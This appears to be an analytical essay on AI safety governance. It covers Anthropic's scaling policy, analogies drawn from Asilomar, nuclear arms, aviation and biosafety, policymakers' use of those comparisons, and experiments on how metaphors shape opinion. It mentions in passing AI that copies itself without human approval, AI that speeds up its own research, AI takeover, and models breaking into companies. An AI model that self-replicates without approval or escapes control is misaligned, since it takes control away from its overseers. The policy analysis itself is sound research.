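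Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company must delay a highly capable model in two cases. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead, meaning that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, so Anthropic has to match them. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, and would seriously consider it, but does not commit to it.

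Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. It supported the trial by Hong and colleagues to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous and out of date because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, careless ones would set the pace of development, and it doubted that any company could meet the strictest security standards without government help.

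In a criticism included in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, policy advocate Nathan Calvin accuses Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The comparison with biology partly supports him. A laboratory without a biosafety level 4 facility should not work on Ebola, even if a rival is about to. But funders and governments hold the rival to the same rule. Anthropic's retreat is therefore better evidence against making a graded safety scale voluntary than against the scale itself.

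Later events showed how much the measurement problem matters. A company can reach the policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research if automation plausibly helps to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

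On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold, judging by the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than by its current models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a regulator would struggle to enforce a threshold that depends on a developer's forecast. Anthropic's head, Amodei, now wants legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

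### The people left out

In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private. The historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's main legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, more than any particular rule. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, doubts that Asilomar deserves its reputation. In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy*, she points to a loss of public trust, because people feel that technology policy affects their lives but that they have little chance to shape it. Blue and Hogan make the same complaint about the AI meeting of 2017. The institute published the results but gave outsiders no say in the agenda, and leading critics of the industry were absent.

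Defenders can answer that a small group of experts could act before anyone had been harmed, and that their agreement did not prevent elected bodies from acting later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings on recombinant DNA, stopped the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work continue with some extra precautions, and the city made the rules binding on private companies too.

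This supports letting experts act first, but gives little support for leaving them in charge. Participants in the 1975 meeting who met again in 2000 concluded that their model no longer suited biology, because opinion had become polarised and many scientists now had commercial interests. In 2015 leading scientists urged colleagues not to attempt heritable changes to the human genome, but three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. AI companies have far larger commercial interests than the biologists of 1975 did, so a coalition that wants public trust would find it hard to rely on the companies' word alone.

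### Containment after the weights are public

Biosafety rules assume that dangerous material is contained in a laboratory. A model with published weights is no longer contained, and the main ASL-3 protections don't apply to it. The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the model can use it without them, and protecting the weights from theft no longer helps once they are public. Vermeer's comparison with genetic engineering was meant for this kind of accessible AI, and biology does offer some ways to respond to the problem.

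One possible safeguard is modeled on the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, which were supposed to be safe even if they escaped. A developer could try leaving hazardous biology out of a model's training data, so that users can get less dangerous information from the published copy. This protection is imperfect because someone with the missing data and enough computing power could train the model on it.

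Biologists also publish dangerous information, such as the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, but making the virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well. Hong's volunteers found the practical steps very hard, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Governments could strengthen this screening whether or not they restrict open-weight models. Stronger screening would not prevent cyberattacks, which may require only a downloaded model and an ordinary computer.

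Open-weight developers can cite a precedent from biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. Publication helped because defenders could use the sequence faster than anyone could misuse it. Whether the same is true of a particular model depends on what the model can do, and its developer has to find that out before publishing the weights.

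## Speeches, statements and reports: who uses which analogy and for what

Scholars can spend a whole paper on how far AI resembles a bomb or an aircraft, but the executives and officials who argue over AI rules usually make the comparison in a sentence or two, in a speech, a hearing or an open letter. These texts are good evidence of who used a comparison, when, and what they wanted at the time, but not of what the speaker believes, because staff write many speeches and most speakers want something from the audience. They also don't show whether any listener changed sides.

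Famous remarks are also a biased sample, because reporters repeat striking comparisons and leave out the dull paragraphs around them. A few quotations can show that someone has used an analogy to support a particular demand, but not how often people do so.

### What researchers have counted

Researchers have done more to prepare for counting analogies than to count them. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) offers a common set of labels for metaphors in AI policy debates. Stone began with the 685 entries in MetaNet, a database of conventional metaphors such as ARGUMENT is WAR. He split each entry into the idea and the image, then grouped the images by hand, so that "battlefield" and "invading a territory" both went under WAR. He then compared his groups with 82 published studies of metaphor in political language. These studies had used "conflict", "battle" and "war" for much the same thing, which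 made their results hard to compare. Stone ended up with 22 main frames and 27 variants, such as JOURNEY/RACE, a variant of JOURNEY.

Stone offers the scheme as a tool for later studies and does not use it to count comparisons in AI speeches. He also leaves open whether two people using it would sort the same speech the same way. The scheme has no separate frames for nuclear, aviation and biology comparisons, so it would be rather coarse for studying them. Stone treats an "arms race" as a blend of WAR and RACE, which would suit a call for a new Manhattan Project. A call for nuclear inspectors fits better under POLICING or LEGAL ORDER, and a comparison to an airliner would probably go under MACHINE/TRANSIT. A researcher who wanted to track which of the three fields a speaker drew on would have to record that separately.

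Other researchers have examined texts, and Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* surveys their work. Those who studied the European Union's AI Act found bland images of journeys, tools and wars. An analysis of UNESCO's guidance on AI in education found that it treats AI as a coach or partner. Studies of news coverage found AI development framed as a war, a race and a dance. Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors from a representative sample of Americans over 12 months, but to study how the public sees AI rather than how lawmakers argue. *Metaphors for AI* found no academic analysis of metaphors in the AI safety debate.

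None of these studies links the analogy a speaker uses to their position on a safety measure. Hatz's review comes closest because it reports what scholars recommend, but it doesn't compare scholars who reason from nuclear cases with people who reason from other cases.

### Public uses since 2018

The examples below are illustrations, not a representative sample. War on the Rocks quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

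| Date and occasion | Speaker | Comparison | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018, South by Southwest festival | Elon Musk | Nuclear warheads, which he called less dangerous than AI | A public body to oversee developers |
| May 2023, Senate hearing | Sam Altman, OpenAI | The printing press, and the IAEA | A licensing agency for the most capable models |
| May 2023, company post | Altman and two OpenAI colleagues | The IAEA for future systems, the internet for current ones | International inspection above a threshold, no licences below it |
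| May 2023, open statement | Over 350 researchers and executives | Pandemics and nuclear war | "A global priority", with no measure named |
| July 2023, UN Security Council | Zhang Jun, China's ambassador | A runaway horse | A central role for the UN |
| November 2023, business forum in Abu Dhabi | Omar Al Olama, AI minister of the United Arab Emirates | The printing press | No excessive regulation |
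| March 2024, meeting in Beijing | Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio | Cold War cooperation to avoid nuclear catastrophe | Red lines, for example against AI that copies itself without human approval |
| May 2024, social media | Yann LeCun, Meta | Jet airliners, as someone might have imagined them in 1925 | No urgent effort to control AI that nobody can yet design |
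| November 2024, annual report | US-China Commission | The Manhattan Project | A national programme to acquire advanced AI first |
| January 2025, Davos | Ding Xuexiang, Chinese vice-premier | A car that needs brakes | Safeguards before more speed |
| February 2025 | Chris Wright | "Manhattan Project 2" | Victory in the AI race |
| May 2025, Senate hearing | Ted Cruz, Republican senator | The internet of the 1990s | Light regulation |
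| May 2025, same hearing | Altman | The internet | Investment in infrastructure, and no heavy system of prior approval |
| January 2026, Davos | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | No advanced chips for China |
| June 2026, Amazon conference | John Ratcliffe, CIA director | "Digital nuclear weapons" | Faster adoption of AI by the CIA |

The Commission and OpenAI both used the nuclear comparison but made opposing demands. The Commission wanted Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, with long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and priority access to supplies. OpenAI wanted an outside authority with power over every large project, including its own.

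Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out that idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They expected that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would eventually have to answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely developers deploy their models. Tracking the use of chips and energy would make the scheme more practical. Companies could start voluntarily and individual countries could follow, without waiting for a treaty. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier models improve each year. They thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be too risky and difficult, partly because it would require something like global surveillance.

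In the same post, OpenAI wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold. It judged the risks of the models of 2023 to be in line with those of other internet technologies. It therefore used the nuclear analogy for systems that nobody had built and the internet analogy for the products it was already selling. A reader who accepts both analogies would leave OpenAI alone at first and inspect it later. That may have been sensible, given what those models could do, but it also suited the company.

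Ratcliffe's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons is harder to connect with a demand. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), it comes between a warning that AI is raising the stakes of competition with adversaries and a promise to give CIA officers the best tools. He then argues that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach. AFP, in The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, interpreted the remark as a tacit defence of government control over releases. Eighteen days earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models. OpenAI had since agreed to let officials vet, client by client, the partners who could use GPT-5.6. Critics called this licensing in practice. The published text of the speech mentions none of these events. But Ratcliffe's argument for moving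 quickly is compatible with AFP's interpretation, since a government that thinks it has a new kind of weapon may want to use it quickly and also decide who else gets it.

People can also use the aviation analogy to support opposing demands. Amodei cites the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for a regulator. LeCun argued that engineers could not have made jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet engine, and that the same is true of AI that exceeds human intelligence. Both positions fit the history, since regulators learned from accidents as aircraft developed and did not write rules for jets in advance. The analogy cannot settle whether anyone would have time to learn from the first serious AI accident.

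Some speakers use different analogies for different policies, or change them over time. Amodei used nuclear weapons to argue against selling chips to China, and aircraft to argue for a regulator at home. He has also compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, according to Minval. In 2023 Altman asked senators for a licensing agency, citing the IAEA as a precedent. When he returned in 2025, he compared AI with the internet, and when Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed European system of prior approval, he said it would be disastrous. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman had never asked for licences on ordinary models, so the reversal is smaller than it appears. But between the two hearings a new administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office, and OpenAI needed its help with data centres. OpenAI's interests explain his change of tone at least as well as a change of mind does.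 Musk kept the same comparison, but he founded xAI to build AI five years after calling it more dangerous than nuclear warheads.

Neither Chinese official in the table compared AI to nuclear weapons. Their images, a runaway horse and a car without brakes, suggest that AI needs to be controlled, but not that only some countries may have it. The non-proliferation analogy does suggest that restriction, and American chip controls already treat China as a country to exclude. But two remarks are too few to show a pattern, and the Chinese scientists at the Beijing meeting did endorse a comparison with the Cold War.

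### The 2023 statement on extinction

Eight days after OpenAI's post, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but no leader of Meta did. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), so did professors from Chinese universities and specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Other signatories included public figures from countries without a frontier developer, such as Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, and Baburam Bhattarai, a former prime minister of Nepal.

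The sentence is barely an analogy. It ranks AI with two other dangers without comparing how they work, so it doesn't imply that AI needs an inspectorate or a quarantine. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, went further in the press release. He called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the first bomb, and pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. He concluded from these cases that governments should build institutions early, but the signatories had endorsed only the sentence.

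Hendrycks left measures out of the statement on purpose. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks or remedies, and he thought a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. If so, it made existing opinions public and did not need to change any.

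The pause letter, published two months earlier, did name a measure, and few people at the leading laboratories signed it. This suggests that executives found the centre's statement easier to sign because it named none. But the two texts also differed in other ways. The pause letter asked companies to stop their own most valuable work, which executives would have resisted however briefly it was worded. The centre also showed its statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, before circulating it within the laboratories, and these famous early names may have encouraged others to sign.

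The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the statement even though he does not believe that AI threatens human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he writes that he signed because he would put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a serious risk but no reason to panic. He thought spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a very low bar. After seeing headlines about extinction, he decided that he should have paid more attention to that word. He had grouped AI with nuclear weapons and synthetic biology in a talk a month before, so the comparison probably let him read the statement as his own view rather than persuading him of anything new.

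Schneier's account strongly supports the idea that loose comparisons let people with different beliefs sign the same text, though it comes from one person who was embarrassed by the coverage. The proposals of other signatories also fit the idea, since they agreed that the problem was important but not on who should hold power over it. Altman had already proposed inspectors, Hendrycks went on to advocate deterrence between rival AI powers, and Representative Ted Lieu went on to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act.

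Leaving out measures did not bring in everyone. LeCun had no policy to object to, but he rejected the premise that AI was close to threatening humanity. The wording of the danger can also exclude people. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for international limits on AI, warned of losing meaningful human control and did not rest its case on extinction, because its organisers expected most heads of state and organisations to refuse to sign otherwise. The appeal did name a kind of measure, so a coalition can sometimes agree on a remedy if the description of the danger is broad enough.

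### Electricity, the internet, encryption and the printing press

Opponents of safety rules use their own analogies, mostly to useful technologies that spread widely. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's deep-learning team, called AI the new electricity in 2017. In 2024 he used a similar analogy to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. An electric motor can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thought lawmakers should regulate these applications rather than the motor. The comparison makes it seem unreasonable to hold a model's developer responsible for what customers do with it.

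Electricity is a less convenient precedent than this suggests, since governments license power stations and set safety standards for the grid as well as for appliances. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) links the electricity comparison to a way of designing law. If AI is an enabling technology like electricity, its risks depend on where people use it, and the European Union's AI Act accordingly sorts many systems by application. Regulators then concentrate on particular uses, after developers have already decided what the model can do. Comparisons with nuclear plants, aviation and medicines lead to testing before deployment, monitoring and incident reports. This is a useful guide to which analogy suits which law, but the evidence is mostly that the laws resemble the analogies. European product-safety law was decades old when the Commission drafted the AI Act,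 so the drafters could have followed that law without thinking about electricity. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues consider all such comparisons a trap, and would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises.

Senator Cruz uses the comparison with the internet to argue against requiring approval before AI systems are released. In the 1990s, President Clinton and Congress regulated the internet lightly, and American companies came to dominate it. Cruz credits the policy for that success and wants the same for AI. But Senator Blumenthal, concerned about harm to users, argued at the 2023 hearing that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

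Encryption is the best precedent for open-weight developers. The American government once treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Supporters of the PGP encryption program got around the rules by publishing its code as a printed book, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls. Anyone who compares model weights to encryption can argue that export licences are futile and that limits on publication are censorship. Sherman's point that export controls on software have a poor record relies on similar history. Vermeer's caution about copying the governance of encryption seems justified, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds weaknesses in software can help an attacker as easily as a defender.

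The printing press analogy makes caution look foolish. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atomic bomb. Altman said he hoped it would be like the press. Al Olama uses the analogy to warn regulators. In his account, calligraphers in the Ottoman Empire feared for their jobs, the sultan banned printing, and the Middle East fell behind for two centuries. Historians dispute that there was a general ban. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul in the 1490s, though an official press for Ottoman Turkish opened only in the 1720s. The story appeals to a government that wants to attract AI companies, and it makes supporters of safety rules look like people protecting their own trade.

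### The objection from present harms

Some researchers favour regulation but object to the comparisons with catastrophe. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the extinction statement by asking why AI should rank with an ongoing pandemic and a nuclear danger that Russia's war in Ukraine had made immediate. They argued that AI executives who really thought their models might kill everyone soon should have shut down their data centres and handed the work to governments. If the executives thought the danger was distant, more urgent harms should come first, including growing inequality and the use of AI by governments and companies to undermine freedom. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* lists further complaints from critics, including exploited labour, stolen data and heavy use of resources.

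Their criticism about power bears most directly on coalitions. Lazar and colleagues argue that a technology's greatest risks come from the people who control it, and that the executives had proposed rules that would strengthen their own position. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes such rules easier to defend, because nobody wants nuclear weapons to have many owners. Few companies could afford constant audits and military-grade security, so the public would have to trust the firms that had raised the alarm. OpenAI's plan gives the critics some support. The company proposed that the international agency focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say, so most present harms would have been outside the agency's remit.

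Defenders can reply that OpenAI asked for stricter rules on its own future models and none on smaller rivals. That addresses the fear that small developers would immediately need licences, but not the fear that a newcomer would face expensive rules just as it caught up. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety anticipated the complaint about priorities by calling it crucial to deal with the harms that people already suffer. Hendrycks added that governments and the industry should confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate risks. In principle they can do both, although legislators have limited time and a bill on one subject often displaces another. The Center's answer also doesn't address who gains from the rules.

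The events of June 2026 complicate the charge that nuclear analogies benefit large developers. American officials who talked about frontier models as weapons took two of them away from Anthropic, one of the largest developers. A nuclear comparison can therefore lead the government to take control of an established company's product. OpenAI, which accepted vetting of its partners, kept a limited release. The comparison may not benefit large developers as a group, but it might benefit those that cooperate with security officials.

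The same person can also worry about both present harms and catastrophe. Schneier signed the statement and then endorsed Lazar and colleagues' argument that current harms deserve more weight. Suspicion of the large companies is an even less reliable basis for a coalition. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI start-ups, ranked AI with electricity and microchips and accused some executives of using safety fears to shut out competitors. Lazar and colleagues shared that suspicion but wanted precautionary rules and stronger public institutions, while Andreessen wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could.

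## Surveys and experiments: whether a comparison changes opinions

Speeches show that people use an analogy, but only an experiment can show whether hearing it changes opinions. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same problem, then ask everyone what to do about it. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is due to the wording. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and the dispute over them gives some idea of how much comparing AI to nuclear weapons or aviation could change opinions.

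### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools or less poverty.

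In a second experiment, with 253 American adults, the reports differed by a single word, and the gap was about as large. It disappeared when people just supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. Readers apparently had to think of crime itself as a beast or a virus. For another group, the metaphor appeared in the last sentence instead of the first, and it didn't affect which aspects of the problem they wanted to investigate. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what comes after it. Hardly any readers thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most said the statistics had.

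These experiments had no neutral version of the report. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added one in which crime was simply a "problem". They also tested a text without the other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, one Dutch and one American, they asked people to rank five remedies before and after reading. Support for enforcement rose after reading about crime, but by about the same amount whichever word the text used. Their first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, so they ran a fourth with 1,026 people and again found no effect of the metaphor.

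The reply concerned how to classify one of the five remedies, a neighbourhood watch programme with more community outreach. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people rate each remedy from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). Neighbourhood watch scored 37 in 2014, down from 59 in their earlier ratings. Steen and colleagues had followed the earlier classification and counted it as enforcement. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform and looked only at people's first choices, "beast" raised support for enforcement by about 5 points, both in the original-text version of Steen's largest experiment and in a new experiment of their own.

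This result is fragile because it depends on how researchers classify one answer. Under the old classification, the pooled data pointed the other way. The better evidence in the reply comes from an experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and asked people to choose between street patrols and education.

| Experiment | People analysed | Task | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
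|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, first of 2011 | 455 students with usable answers | Propose a remedy | 74% | 56% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, second of 2011 | 253 adults, less a few unusable answers | Propose a remedy | 71% | 54% |
| Steen and colleagues, fourth | 697 of the 1,026, without the neutral group | Rank five remedies (first choice) | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, second of 2015 | 521 adults | Choose between two remedies | 61% | 53% |

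The metaphor probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor affected people's opinions more than their political party did. But in the two-remedy experiment, 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times the difference the metaphor made.

Experiments on other subjects have also found mostly small effects. Across 91 experiments on political metaphors from 2000 to 2017, with almost 35,000 participants, the pooled effect was *d* = 0.11. This statistic expresses the difference between two groups in units of the usual spread of opinion:

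*d* = (average with the metaphor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If half the readers of a neutral text support a measure, and opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.11 would raise support to about 54 per cent. This may be an overestimate, since effects tended to be larger in journal experiments than in dissertations and conference papers.

Changing a few words had almost no effect (*d* = 0.04). Texts that organised a whole subject around a comparison, such as covering an election as a military campaign, had a larger effect (*d* = 0.22), which would raise support from 50 to about 59 per cent. A witness who explains how nuclear inspectors work and applies each step to chips might therefore persuade more people than an official who mentions "digital nuclear weapons" in passing. But metaphors affected people's beliefs about a problem more than their attitudes, and had no clear effect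 on their intentions. A comparison could convince a legislator that AI is dangerous without persuading them to vote for licensing.

### Extinction, jobs and children

The largest experiments on descriptions of AI varied the kind of danger, not the historical comparison. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, the digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, according to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Whichever headlines they read, people were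 much more concerned about the immediate risks.

This is good evidence against one version of the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Ordinary readers can evidently worry about both, so a coalition that warns of catastrophe need not lose people who care about bias or surveillance. But Lazar and colleagues mainly worried about what governments and executives would do, and the review points out that the experiments don't show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. Another limit is that Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and a person can become more worried about catastrophe without deciding whether the remedy is a treaty, a certificate or a ban.

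*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect an AI takeover with their own lives. It also cites internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. This evidence is weaker, because a search doesn't show whether someone wants regulation or what kind they want.

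The two findings are compatible, since a headline can make someone more worried without making them join a campaign. The paper is also an argument for a strategy. Its authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public engagement with AI risk. They wanted to find messages that would create public demand for rules.

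Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the fear of nuclear war, which is also existential, did mobilize people because it was close to their experience. Campaigners of the 1950s and 1960s remembered the Second World War, and schoolchildren learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The 1983 film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on the United States, could draw on those memories. By this reasoning, comparing AI to the bomb might help people picture an abstract danger, but it might equally remind them that AI has destroyed no cities. The message test compared themes such as jobs and extinction, so it can't show which effect is more likely.

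### What people compare AI to without prompting

Few Americans seem to think of AI as a weapon, an aircraft or a pathogen. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked a nationally representative sample to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups, none of which was a weapon, an aircraft or a pathogen. The most common were a tool and a brain (about 10 per cent each), a search engine (9 per cent), and an assistant and a robot (8 per cent each). The only group with a cold overall tone was the thief, with 57 answers. Over the period, people increasingly compared AI to a teacher, friend or assistant and less often to a computer.

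The question probably contributed to this result, because respondents had to give a metaphor for how AI works. Someone who compares AI to a calculator when explaining it may still think of a reactor when asked whether it needs a licence. The answers also predate the 2026 disclosures about models breaking into real companies. Even so, they suggest that most listeners would find a politician's comparison of AI to the bomb unfamiliar, which might make it more striking or easier to dismiss.

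People's metaphors for AI helped predict their attitudes to it. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, and how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, raised this to 21 per cent. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. But Cheng and colleagues did not assign the metaphors at random, so the distrust may have come first. An artist who already distrusted AI companies, for example, had good reason to choose the word "thief". The study also measured trust and willingness to use AI, which are different from support for a law, since a person may trust a chatbot with an email and still want the government to test the next model.

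### How a poll question can supply the comparison

Polls usually find that most people support regulating AI, but some include a comparison in the question. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. About 70 per cent said yes. Because everyone heard the comparison, the result can't be used to work out how many people wanted an AI agency anyway and how many approved because they trust the rules for medicines. Asking a random half of the sample about the agency without mentioning medicines would have separated the two.

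Rethink Priorities also found 51 per cent support for a pause on some AI research, while YouGov polls that worded the question differently found 58 to 61 per cent. The samples differed too, but the gap is at least as large as most of the effects in the metaphor experiments. A campaign that cites only the higher figures may be reporting an effect of the question's wording.

More recent polls need similar care. In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans. This is strong support across parties, and the result is more credible because the sponsor has no obvious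 interest in slowing AI down. But Gallup combined safety with data security, which is popular for other reasons, and did not tell respondents that China might gain from the delay.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, sponsored a poll of 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025. About three-quarters wanted strong regulation, and 64 per cent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing and people who want a permanent ban. Both groups could sign a petition against building it now, but they would disagree once a developer claimed to have proved it safe and controllable.

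A survey question about a treaty can also omit what a country would give up by joining. The questionnaire in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on public preferences for regulation, does better because it asks whether the respondent's country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces national sovereignty. A respondent who agrees has accepted some loss of sovereignty, at least in principle, but has not specifically agreed to admit inspectors to a data centre.

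Public opinion on AI may also have little influence on politicians. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people surveyed in five countries in June 2025, about 2,000 in each, ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Where the public pays little attention, officials, companies and organised groups have more freedom to settle the rules among themselves, so their opinions matter more for coalitions than the average voter's.

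### Experts and officials

The Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 56 per cent of the American AI experts it surveyed were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The figure for the public was 58 per cent. The experts were far more optimistic than the public about AI's effects, so the similarity suggests that optimism about a technology need not lead someone to oppose regulation.

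A 2022 survey of language-technology researchers by Julian Michael and colleagues asked whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent agreed. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a less extreme wording, so the nuclear comparison concealed their serious worry. A movement that insisted on this comparison could turn away researchers who would support testing for lesser disasters.

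Neither survey covered the people who vote on bills or negotiate treaties, and an analogy could affect them more or less than it affects the public. A legislator has advisers and a party line, and has probably heard AI compared to nuclear weapons many times. An official at an aviation regulator knows what certification costs and may be less impressed by a comparison to it. But a legislator who must soon vote on an unfamiliar subject may rely on a comparison more than a member of the public who can answer "don't know".

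### Testing for a coalition

Most of these experiments show people one description and record their opinion within minutes, whereas in political debates people hear rival descriptions for months. A nuclear comparison might have a large effect on its own but almost none after an opponent has compared AI to electricity. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's earlier *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), people who saw both crime metaphors could work out which remedies each one suggested, but this doesn't show which metaphor would have persuaded them in an argument.

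The most important competing comparison in Washington may be the race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use the idea of an arms race to resist regulation at home and weaken agreements abroad. It quotes Senator Cruz's claim that America will win by innovating faster, not by adopting "European-style regulations". An experiment could test whether the race argument persuades people by presenting it beside a proposal for nuclear-style inspection and measuring whether it reduces support for the proposal.

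A comparison can also divide a coalition without changing average support. Suppose that 60 per cent of both security officials and consumer advocates support a compulsory review of new models. A nuclear comparison then raises support among the officials to 70 per cent and lowers it among the advocates to 50 per cent. If the groups are equally large, average support is still 60 per cent and a standard analysis would find no effect, even though the measure has lost its majority among the advocates. To detect this, researchers would have to recruit both groups, decide in advance to compare them, and count how many people in each support the same text.

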